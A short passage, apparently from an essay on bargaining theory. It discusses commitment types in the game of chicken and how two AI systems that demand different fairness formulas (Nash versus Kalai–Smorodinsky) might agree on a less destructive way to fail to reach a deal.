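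Some Crazy types can't meet that condition. A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel can't renegotiate, and one who wants to crash won't try. But a counterpart that refuses to yield because it holds a principle of fairness might well agree. The two AI systems that demanded the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions could each keep insisting on its own formula and agree only on a less destructive way to fail to reach a deal.
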